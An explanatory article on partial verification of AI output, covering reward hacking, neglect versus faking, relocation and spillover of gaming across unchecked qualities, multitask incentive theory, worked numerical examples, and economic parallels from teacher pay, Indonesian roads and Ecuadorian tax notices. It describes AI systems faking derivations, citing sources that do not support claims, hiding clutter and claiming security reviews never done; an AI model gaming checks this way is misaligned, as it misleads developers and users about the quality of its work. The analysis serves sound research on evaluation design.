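# Partial verification: what happens to the unchecked qualities of AI output

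## What does it mean to check only part of an AI's output?

Partial verification means checking some of the qualities that matter in a piece of work and taking the rest on trust. People evaluate much of what AI systems produce this way. For example, they run a test suite on code a model has written without reading the code, or use a script to confirm that a report's references exist without opening them. Tax offices also check selectively, because they cannot audit every line of every return. With AI, though, developers often train the next version of a model on the work that was approved, so the choice of what to check also affects the unchecked qualities of later output.

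### Dimensions, checks and verifiers

An AI's output has several quality dimensions, such as correctness and readability, and it can be good on one and bad on another. Even a single citation has several. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores citations on whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) looks at retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for it. It adds a fourth dimension, which is whether the model relied on the page at all or attached it afterwards to something it would have written anyway. A citation can fail on this dimension even if it passes on the other three.

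Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent the quality of an output as a list of N numbers, one per dimension, which evaluation reduces to a shorter list of K numbers. The share left out, (N − K)/N, measures how partial the verification is. If ten qualities matter in a piece of code and the tests cover four, the share is 0.6. In practice nobody can count dimensions this neatly, since "readability" splits into naming, layout, length and so on, and each of those can be split further. But the model still captures the main point, that evaluation loses information even when nobody makes a mistake.

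A check is any procedure, such as a test, a human review or a model's verdict, that makes approval depend on one quality dimension. The verifier is the person, program or model that carries it out. Even on its own dimension, a check tends to cover less than its name suggests. Unit tests, the usual check on code, compare a program's outputs with the expected ones for a set of inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such checks as necessary conditions, so a failure is evidence that the solution is wrong, but a pass shows only that none of the failures checked for occurred.

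### How approval shapes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) produces an attempt, a verifier gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe a simplified form of GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The model answers the same question several times. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

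Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The push applies to the whole text of the attempt, so if one right attempt contains a clean derivation and the other a lucky guess with some algebra around it, both get the same +1.7.

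A reward that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward. Where no answer key exists, developers often use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a model judge uses to score the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If three desirable criteria are weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last scores 0.7, and any qualities the rubric doesn't list add nothing to that score.

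Selection has much the same effect without training. Someone who generates fifty drafts and keeps one that passes, or who buys the model with the best benchmark score, also favours whatever unchecked qualities tend to accompany a pass or a high score.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, attributes this partly to the compression of many qualities into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, in which case training does not favour the proof.

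Code, citations and mathematics each have a standard version of the problem.

An AI agent can fix a bug and pass every test, yet write long-winded code that ignores the project's conventions and is hard to maintain. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined AI-written code that passed tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of these pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes), some for poor style and some for worse faults.

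An AI research assistant can cite a real web page on the right subject that does not support its claim. Onweller and colleagues found that this was common even in reports by leading models, whose links nearly always worked.

A student or a model can simplify 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this example to illustrate one of six ways a model can reach a right answer through unsound reasoning.

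### Neglect, faking and verifier error

Gaming means winning approval in ways that do not deliver the quality the approval should certify. It takes two forms, which call for different responses.

The simplest form of failure is neglect, in which the AI puts less work into an unchecked quality and does nothing to hide it. For example, if no test checks variable names, the AI may use names like a, b and c2, and anyone who opens the file can see that the code is hard to read.

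Faking means making an absent quality appear to be present. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a home-cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter. Such a robot may learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The owner could see at a glance if the robot had neglected the room, but discovers the faking only when looking for something that was put in the wrong place, such as the scissors.

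Verifier error occurs when a quality is checked but the verifier gives the wrong verdict. For example, a rubric for medical answers may require both the dose of a drug and a warning about kidney disease, and the judge may pass an answer that gives only the dose. A producer can exploit such errors. The remedy is a better verifier, but that doesn't help with a quality the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate these problems. They compare the judge used in training with three stronger judges on the same criteria to isolate verifier error. They then have strong judges compare answers with and without the rubric to identify what it omits.

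The line between a verifier error and an unchecked dimension is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If a program gives right outputs on every tested input and wrong ones elsewhere, we can call that a verifier error about correctness, or we can treat correctness on untested inputs as a separate, unchecked dimension, depending on how finely we divide the dimensions. The remedy depends on whether an existing check went wrong or there was no check.

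None of these words implies intention. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so if hiding clutter scores well, the robot can learn to do it without planning to deceive anybody. It can also be hard to tell faking from incompetence. The cancelled sixes might be a fake derivation of an answer the model already had, or a mistake that happened to give the right answer, and the text alone often won't show which it is.

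### What a new check does to the other dimensions

When an evaluator starts checking one quality of an AI's output, that quality will normally improve, or at least appear to. The unchecked qualities can improve, get worse, or stay the same.

When only some qualities of an AI's output are checked, the unchecked ones may stay the same. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) compared three search agents trained with rewards for right answers to the model all three started from. The agents cited passages they had not used about as often as the original model did. The reward contained no term for honest citation, so training did not penalize wrong citations and the behavior persisted.

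Relocation is a rise in gaming on one dimension caused by a check on another. For example, suppose a model sometimes invents references, so its developers add a check that every link opens. The model stops inventing references but starts citing real pages that do not say what it claims. More links now open, but the reader is no better off, and may be worse off, because a dead link at least warns that the reference could be false.

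Spillover occurs when checking one dimension of an output improves another that is unchecked. Wen and colleagues argue that checking final answers can improve reasoning in this way, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, if sound derivations succeed nine times in ten and unsound ones three times in ten, rewarding right answers will favour sound derivations on average, even though no verifier reads them. The advantage disappears when the model can guess or recall the answer as reliably as it can derive it.

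The same check can affect unchecked qualities differently from task to task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026) applied the same kind of answer-only training to forty tasks, and the measures of reasoning quality rose on some and fell on others.

Much also turns on what faking costs. The faking threshold is the level of capability above which faking a quality costs the producer less than supplying it. For a model, "cost" means the computation that an attempt takes and the difficulty of hitting on a successful one during training. Consider a check that asks only whether a summary sounds faithful to a paper. A weak model may do best by copying sentences out of the paper, because its inventions read wrong. A stronger one can write a convincing summary from the title alone, and for that model the honest route has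 become the expensive one. Wang and colleagues describe the consequence for reasoning: once training discovers that fabrication is the cheaper way to the same score, the model shifts towards it. A stricter check can make faking dearer and so raise the threshold. (The "capability threshold" that Wang and Huang conjecture is something else, the point at which an agent moves from gaming an evaluation to actively degrading the evaluation system.)

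### Why a gap does not show that the check caused it

Much of the evidence on partial verification shows high checked quality and low unchecked quality. This gap alone does not establish that checking caused the difference, because unchecked qualities are often harder to produce. People check what is easy to check, which is often easy to produce as well. Wang and Huang give formatting as an example of an easy quality and factual accuracy as an example of a hard one. The three citation checks of Onweller and colleagues are designed to increase in difficulty, from opening a link to comparing facts, numbers and dates with the source. One would expect models to do worst on the last check even if no developer had ever rewarded a working link.

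You can't tell from a single measurement, taken after a check is added, how the check affected the unchecked qualities. Suppose a developer adds a link check, after which 95 per cent of a model's links work and its sources support 50 per cent of its claims, a gap of 45 points. Before the check, 70 per cent of the links worked. If the sources supported 50 per cent of claims then, the check didn't change support. If they supported 65 per cent, gaming has relocated from links to support. If they supported 40 per cent, there was spillover, and support improved too.

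Maintainers' judgement is also an imperfect standard of comparison. METR asked maintainers to review human-written changes that the projects had accepted long before, without telling them who wrote the changes, and they approved only 68 per cent. Part of the raw gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is therefore noise in human judgement, and METR adjusts for it. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise, so METR draws no conclusion about the limits of the agents' abilities. Its comparison also does not show whether training on tests made their code worse.

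Two kinds of evidence are better. The first is a comparison before and after the check is introduced, with the same starting model, tasks and measure of the unchecked quality. (A quality is "unchecked" if approval does not depend on it, even though the study has to measure it.) Khan and Bhuyan's work shows why the "before" measurement matters. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, about one in seven of their trained agents' citations was unfaithful, but the starting model did about as badly. Without the starting model's result, a reader might have blamed the reward for the unfaithful citations.

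An unchecked quality can also fall during training while the checked one rises. Difficulty explains why a quality is low, but not why a model would get worse at something it could already do. Mahmoud and colleagues report a pattern of this kind, in which answers became more complete but less correct and less concise.

A fall in an unchecked quality may not be due to the check, since training changes many things at once. Khan and Bhuyan concede that their agents differ from the starting model in having had extra training, in having trained on search data, and in the reward, and that their comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. The cleanest design compares two training runs that differ only in the check. Their samples would probably have detected a shift of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one, so a finding of no change does not rule out a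 small relocation or spillover.

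## Why would checking one quality make the others worse?

The best-developed reason to expect that checking one quality would make the others worse comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Performance pay makes such a worker try harder but also directs attention towards the measured parts. If attention is limited, the other parts get less.

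### Teachers and test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary, because they expected teachers paid by test scores to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and written expression and concentrate on the basic skills that standardised exams test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

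In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The best rate of pay for test scores is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of a little more on thinking. C₁₂ measures how much work on basic skills raises the cost to the teacher of extra work on thinking, and C₂₂ how fast that cost rises with work on thinking itself. Their ratio is the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher drops for each unit added to basic skills. Suppose effort on basic skills is worth 1, effort on thinking is worth 2, and each unit added to the former displaces half a unit of the latter. The expression comes to 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the school should pay nothing for test scores. (The full formula also divides by a term for noisy scores and the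 teacher's dislike of risk, which weakens the incentive without changing its sign.)

The sign of C₁₂ matters most. If it is positive, the two kinds of effort are substitutes, so paying for one draws effort away from the other. If it is negative, they are complements, so drilling the basics makes it easier to teach thinking, and the school should pay more for test scores than it otherwise would. The theory therefore doesn't imply that measuring one thing always harms the rest.

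The case for a fixed wage is clearest in another of their examples, a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and without these the job is worth nothing. The best contract therefore has no bonus for speed. The proof assumes that the builder is happy to work up to some number of hours without extra pay and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, and so follows the owner's wishes. If the owner offers even a small bonus for speed, the builder is no longer indifferent and spends all the hours on speed.

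A trial in 230 Pakistani schools supports the prediction fairly well. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared pay based on test scores with pay based on a manager's evaluation. Both raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes under test-based pay. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policies, lists socioemotional development among those outcomes. Test-based pay also lowered the quality of teaching. The managers could presumably consider more than the exam measured, so the trial is evidence against narrow incentives, not against incentives in general.

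Performance pay can lead to faking as well as neglect. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to statewide test questions.

### The same argument for an AI model

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied the argument to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but can't reliably reward it for letting other drivers in. The developer may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly than the technology allows, and sometimes to give no reward at all for a quality that is easy to measure.

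Wang and Huang turned this into a formal model of AI training. Besides the N qualities of an output and the K that the evaluation covers, it includes a budget B of effort. The AI divides this budget among the qualities, each of which depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The developer values the output at the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by its true weight wᵢ. The AI behaves as though it were maximising a similar sum with different, "effective" weights:

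- for a checked quality, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unchecked quality, (1 − λ)wᵢ

The reward weight rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards quality i. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the AI's behaviour. One could estimate it by comparing the AI's behaviour with and without evaluation. Wang and Huang assume only that the AI behaves as if it computed such a sum, not that it actually does.

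When the AI puts some effort into every quality, its best division of effort satisfies a first-order condition. The quality gained from the last unit of effort, multiplied by the effective weight, must be the same for every quality. Otherwise the AI could gain by moving a unit of effort from one quality to another. The developer's ideal division satisfies the same condition, with the true weights in place of the effective weights.

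Under Proposition 1 of the paper, no unchecked quality gets more effort than it would in the ideal division, and the output is worth less than the ideal. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for unchecked qualities and higher for checked ones, because the reward adds to their weight. If an unchecked quality got more than its ideal effort, diminishing returns would make the last unit spent there yield less than in the ideal division. The first-order condition would then push every other quality past its ideal effort too, since each has a ratio at least as high. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible. The output is worth less than the ideal because no other division is as good as the ideal one.

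The proposition compares the AI with an ideal, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a check. To find that out, we have to solve the model before and after the check is added.

### A worked example

The calculations in this example are this reference's own and use Wang and Huang's model. A program has three qualities (correctness, readability and security), each with a true weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 12. The reward weight is 1 on every checked quality, and the alignment gap is 0.8. A checked quality therefore has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and an unchecked one has an effective weight of 0.2. Because of the square roots, the optimal effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its effective weight, so a checked quality gets 25 times the effort of an unchecked one.

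| What the developer checks | Correctness | Readability | Security | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| Correctness and readability | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.49 | 5.34 |
| All three | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Nothing | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Adding a check on readability lowers security from 0.67 to 0.49, which is relocation through neglect. The program is still worth more overall, 5.34 instead of 4.67, because readability was so poor before that the gain there outweighs the losses elsewhere.

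If security instead has a true weight of 3 and nothing else changes, adding the readability check lowers the total value from 8.78, with only correctness checked, to 8.57. Readability improves by 1.67, but correctness falls by 0.67 and security falls by 0.40, which counts three times. The readability check lowers the total once security is worth more than about 2.6 times as much as either of the other qualities. If the developer had added a security check instead, the total would have risen to 10.80.

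A check can shift problems into the unchecked qualities and still improve the output overall. Whether it does depends on how much the unchecked qualities matter, so neither a decline in one of them nor a large gain in the checked quality is enough to show whether the check was worthwhile.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, and intend it to predict such problems before deployment. A developer would estimate the true weights by asking experts or users, and get the reward weights from the reward model (the model that scores outputs in training). For example, if human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward model will give too much weight to user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the index will predict sycophancy.

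I'd trust the index only for comparing qualities with each other, though. Wang and Huang also claim that a checked quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight, and the example contradicts this. If the true weights are equal again, only correctness is checked, and its reward weight is halved to 0.5, the index for correctness is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. That is below 1, which by their rule means under-investment. Yet correctness gets 9.8 units of effort, against an ideal of 4, because the other two qualities have an index of only 0.2.

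### Why no checks at all comes out best

In the last row of the table, an AI that nobody checks does as well as one checked on everything, which looks absurd. When security has triple weight, the unchecked AI does even better than the checked one. Its value is 11.49, the highest possible, compared with 10.79 for an AI checked on all three qualities with a reward weight of 1.

In this model, only the proportions between effective weights matter. With no checks, every effective weight is one fifth of the true weight, so the AI divides its effort just as the developer would. It also spends the whole budget, however weak its motivation. As in the fixed-wage result, where the builder without a bonus follows the owner's wishes, the unchecked AI follows whatever share of the developer's aims it has absorbed.

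That fails for a model that learns only from checks. Such a model has an alignment gap of 1, which Wang and Huang exclude by assumption. Without checks, all its effective weights are zero, so nothing favours good work over bad work or no work. The underlying difference, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, is that people already have aims of their own, whereas an AI's goal is in principle the one its designer gives it.

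In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse an agent with no inherent link to what its designer wants. The designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives the agent an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by trading a little of it for more of an included one, so it would not have finished optimising.

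In the worked example with a gap of 1, checking only correctness gives a total of 3.46, checking correctness and readability gives 4.90, and checking all three qualities gives 6, so each added check helps. Adding the readability check still helps when security has triple weight, because security is already at zero and can't fall further. This kind of relocation can happen only if the model supplies some quality that nobody checks.

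Real language models usually begin reinforcement learning with good qualities that can get worse, because they have already learned from a great deal of human writing, much of it readable and roughly honest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example, in which a system that recommends content starts out with high diversity and community well-being. Its designers reward it only for advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

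Wang and Huang describe wider checking and a smaller alignment gap as complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other more valuable. In the equal-weights example they behave more like substitutes, because wider checking helps less when the gap is smaller. Going from one check to three adds 1.33 to the total when the gap is 0.8, but only 0.34 when the gap is 0.5.

### Do the qualities really compete?

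Because the effort budget is fixed, any effort that goes to one quality has to come from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't assume a fixed budget. Their worker can put in more hours at a rising cost, and whether the unmeasured task suffers depends on C₁₂, which is how much effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other.

A language model's budget might be the length of an answer, the computation behind it, or room in the model's weights, and developers can increase all of these. In the case where the readability check did harm, raising the budget by about 5 per cent, from 12 units of effort to 12.6, would restore the total value, but returning security to its earlier level would take about 20 units. A larger budget may therefore make relocation invisible in the total without preventing it.

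The other strong assumption is that each quality depends only on the effort aimed at it. But careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that an unchecked quality can "free-ride" on a checked one in this way, but argue that it still gets too little effort unless the two are perfectly correlated.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't tell a developer whether adding a check will make the unchecked qualities worse. Suppose, in the equal-weights example, that a tenth of the effort spent on readability also counts towards security, since reviewers find holes more easily in clear code. Adding the readability check then raises security from 0.67 to 0.80. This is still below the ideal of 1.96, so under-investment persists, but the check has produced spillover. Security would stay the same if about 7 per cent of the readability effort counted towards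 it, so a fairly weak link between two qualities can reverse the prediction.

In neural network training, the nearest thing to C₁₂ is the relation between the gradients of two rewards. A reward's gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to raise that reward fastest. A single step can raise both rewards if their gradients are compatible, but if the gradients conflict, a step that raises one reward lowers the other. *ORPG* (2026) proposes a method for training on several rewards that handles both cases. On a task that combined helpfulness and safety, most of the improvement came from better coordination of compatible gradients and less from handling conflicts, which suggests that outright conflict was not the main obstacle on that task.

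Other experiments do show competition. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes a dialogue model for online shopping that had to both reason correctly about customers and write fluent replies. Simply adding the two rewards together lowered both reasoning accuracy and reply quality. The effort model predicts something like this, since correctness in the table falls from 3.33 to 2.43 when readability is also checked. But the standard deviation of reasoning performance also rose, from 0.030 with the reasoning reward alone to 0.073 with both, which suggests unstable training as much as scarce effort.

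The best-known conflict is between being correct and being easy to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that training on correct answers alone produced solutions that people found hard to evaluate. Training the model to write solutions that a smaller model could check made them more legible but reduced accuracy, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school maths in the earlier work was about 60 per cent with the checkability training and 80 per cent without it.

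Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for such cases is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from work that nobody can measure. Kim and Lee similarly trained one model only to get the answer right, and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker model could check, while keeping the answer. The first model scored 57.0 per cent alone and 56.9 per cent with the translator, while a single model trained for both jobs scored 22.3 per cent.

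I don't think competition alone explains the 35-point gap. Kim and Lee note that the single model had no room to reason before writing out its proof, which may have been another main cause of the drop. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Still, the result shows that the legibility tax depends on how the developer divides up the work.

An unchecked quality can also deteriorate without any competition for effort, simply because no check prevents it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that when reward depends only on the final answer, the language in which a model reasons before answering can move arbitrarily far from human usage without any loss of reward. They note that this doesn't show drift will occur. In their experiments on grade-school maths with three small models, the language drifted in the two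 that had to learn the task more or less from scratch. The third could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning stayed about as legible under answer-only training as when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

The distinction affects how much a new check would worsen other qualities. If readability declines because effort has gone elsewhere, restoring it takes effort away from something else. If it has merely drifted, a check may restore it with almost no loss elsewhere. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares a smaller model trained with and without a reward for sticking to one language. Without the reward, language consistency gradually got worse. With it, consistency held steady, performance on maths stayed about the same, and performance on coding fell slightly. The decline in consistency therefore looks like mostly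 drift, with a little competition for effort.

Sullivan and Koller argue for a steeper trade-off. They prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that stops making common human mistakes counts as drifting even if its reasoning reads exactly as before. They reply that if the same words now lead to a different answer, their meaning must have changed. That seems too strong to me, since the model may just have stopped making mistakes at the last step. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally, and it does not establish how steep the trade-off is in practice.

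### More tools and thinner coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality dimension (whether the agent used it properly) and that a fixed share α of all pairs of tools adds another (whether the output of one went correctly into the other). With T tools there are then at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. If α = 0.2 and the developer checks one dimension per tool, the checks cover 53 per cent of the 19 dimensions with ten tools, but 9 per cent of the 1,090 dimensions with a hundred. In Proposition 2, they state that coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

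The conclusion that coverage shrinks depends heavily on α staying constant. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, as seems likely in a large collection, the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage does not necessarily shrink.

One might also object that a single evaluator could judge the final result and so cover all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. I find this unconvincing. Evaluators do miss things, but not because they give a single score. The developer's own objective in Wang and Huang's model is also a single number, and an AI rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort ideally. How the AI divides its effort depends on which qualities affect the score, and in what proportions.

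The last part of Proposition 2, that thinner coverage makes the distortion worse than in any system with a given level of coverage, doesn't follow either. It assumes that distortion grows steadily as coverage falls, which Proposition 1 doesn't establish. In the worked example with equal weights and many dimensions, distortion is worst when coverage is one dimension in six, and the output is then worth 75 per cent of the ideal. When coverage is one in a hundred, the output is worth 93 per cent, because a single reward can cause only limited distortion when the AI also gives a little weight to 99 other dimensions.

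The claim does hold for a model that learns only from checks. The value of its output, as a share of the ideal, is the square root of the coverage, so the ten-tool agent reaches 73 per cent and the hundred-tool agent 30 per cent. The danger of adding tools therefore depends on how much of the developer's aims the model has absorbed, which the proposition leaves open. Wang and Huang suggest testing this directly by giving the same base model a small and then a large set of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They report no experiments of their own.

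## When does another check stop faking, and when does it only move it?

A producer can win approval by doing the work or by faking it, and training or selection tends to favour whichever takes less effort. A new check stops faking when it makes faking harder than honest work. Whether the faking then moves to another quality depends on how the qualities are linked. One piece of work may produce several qualities, as a sound derivation produces both an answer and the reasons for it, or each quality may need its own work. Qualities may also draw on the same limited resources or count towards the same total, so that a producer who loses on one can make up the loss on another.

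### One piece of work, two qualities

Suppose a model has to submit the answer to a maths problem along with a derivation. Solving the problem honestly takes 10 units of effort (the numbers here are illustrative) and produces both. Recalling the answer takes 3 units, and inventing a plausible derivation takes 2. If the verifier checks the answer but doesn't read the derivation, faking is the easier way to pass, at 5 units.

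The developer then adds a check on the steps. Inventing a derivation good enough to pass takes 9 units of effort, which brings the total for faking to 12. A model that solved the problem already has a real derivation to show, so honest work still takes 10 units, which is now less than faking.

| Situation | Cost of honest work | Cost of faking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps unchecked | 10 | 5 | Faking |
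| Steps checked | 10 | 12 | Honest work |
| Steps checked, more capable model | 8 | 6 | Faking |

A check can make faking harder just by rejecting most fakes. If each invented derivation takes 2 units of effort and two in nine pass, the model needs 4.5 attempts on average, or 9 units in total. But a check can also make honest work harder by rejecting sound derivations. If it rejected more than one in six, and the model had to solve the problem again each time, honest work would take more than 12 units and faking would be easier despite the check.

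In the last row of the table, the model has become more capable while the check has stayed the same. Honest work now takes 8 units of effort, but faking has fallen from 12 to 6, so faking is easier again. If both fall steadily as capability grows, they are equal, at 9, halfway between the two models' capability levels. That halfway point is the faking threshold. Before the developer checked the steps, even the weaker model was above the threshold. The check raised the threshold above that model's capability, but the later model still exceeded it.

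This need not happen. If greater capability had halved both costs, to 5 and 6, honest work would still have cost less than faking. The threshold matters only if capability lowers the cost of faking faster than the cost of honest work, which is plausible when models improve and the verifier doesn't.

The honest model has an advantage here because it does the derivation once and gets everything that follows from it, whereas a faker has to fake each quality separately. The best checks exploit this. For example, the developer could ask the model to solve the same problem with different numbers. A model that has worked out the method can do this with little extra work, but one that only recalled the answer has no method to reuse and has to solve the problem after all.

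### Separate pieces of work

Now suppose an agent has to write a program and review it for security holes. Again as an illustration, a correct program takes 6 units of effort and one that only looks finished takes 4. A real security review takes 5, and a paragraph claiming that the agent did one takes 1. If nobody checks either, the agent fakes both, with a total effort of 5.

With good tests, the effort needed to write a fake program that passes rises to 9, so the agent now writes a correct program, which takes 6. It still adds the false paragraph, which takes 1. The tests have stopped one kind of faking and left the other unchanged. All the remaining gaming is in the security review, so someone who looked only at the final result might think the tests had pushed it there.

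Part of a field experiment in Indonesia came close to this case. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with government money. After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the villages had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent. On average, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing, though the exact figure depends on assumptions about how much material builders normally lose.

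In randomly chosen villages, the research team handed out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing wages were about 37 per cent of reported wages in villages without the invitations and 18 per cent in villages with them. For materials, the missing share was about 21 per cent without the invitations and 22 per cent with them. Materials made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a road, so the total amount missing barely changed.

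Olken argues that workers came to the meetings and defended their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to count truckloads of gravel. The estimates for materials are too imprecise to rule out a small shift from stealing wages to stealing materials, but they show little sign that officials made up for what they lost on wages. The invitations therefore seem to have reduced theft of wages without changing theft of materials.

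### When only the total matters

Faking moves to an unchecked quality when something links it to a checked one. A shared budget can link them, as in the effort model, where more work on a checked quality leaves less for the others. A shared target can also link them, even if effort is unlimited. For example, a firm pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. If the tax office verifies the revenue, the firm can still report the profit it wants by overstating its costs.

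Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, observed this in Ecuador. Firms there must list their purchases from each supplier, so the tax authority can add up what a firm's customers say they bought from it. It can also consult credit card, customs and bank records. In 2011 and 2012 it used this information on a large scale for the first time, emailing almost 8,000 notices that asked firms to file corrected returns because their reported revenue for 2008, 2009 or 2010 was below the total from these other sources. Those years were over, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had sold or bought.

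Most firms did nothing. Between 11 and 19 per cent filed a corrected return, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived, and about 7 per cent of the emails bounced. The authority also had little power to follow up, and detecting false reports doesn't discourage them if nothing happens afterwards. Ecuadorian law allowed it to prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered the notice by hand.

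For 2009 and 2010, the notices gave the authority's own figure for the firm's revenue, and firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. For 2008, the notices mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount, and firms that raised their reported revenue added only 36 cents per dollar. Many firms therefore seem to have admitted only as much as they thought the authority knew.

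The Ecuadorian firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue they reported. A firm that adds $30 of hidden revenue to its return typically adds $28.80 of new costs, so its taxable profit rises by only $1.20. Firms had to pay 15 per cent of profits to their employees and 25 per cent tax on the rest, so the treasury gains about $0.26. Without the new costs, it would have gained about $6.40.

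Again assuming that other entries stayed unchanged, the firms that filed corrected returns would have owed around $23 million more if they had reported all the revenue the authority had found. But Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices raised about $2 million.

Carrillo and colleagues think it unlikely that these firms were mainly correcting honest mistakes, although a firm that forgot some sales might also have forgotten the related costs. More than a quarter of the notified firms had first reported no revenue at all, and over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000. If firms had forgotten part of their business, the profit rate on that part should resemble the rate they first reported, but the two were uncorrelated. Firms also favoured costs that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

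Still, some of the new costs may have been real. Auditors in Ecuador look for firms with implausibly low profits relative to revenue, so a firm that hides revenue may also hide some real costs to look like a small business with a normal profit rate. When it has to admit the revenue, it can report those real costs along with any invented ones. Carrillo and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. There is stronger evidence that firms kept their taxable profit low than that they invented every cost they added.

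The tax office could respond by auditing costs, but this is expensive. Carrillo and colleagues suggest it may be better to allow deductions only for costs that are easy to verify. The tax office would then have less to check, because an unverifiable cost would no longer reduce the tax bill.

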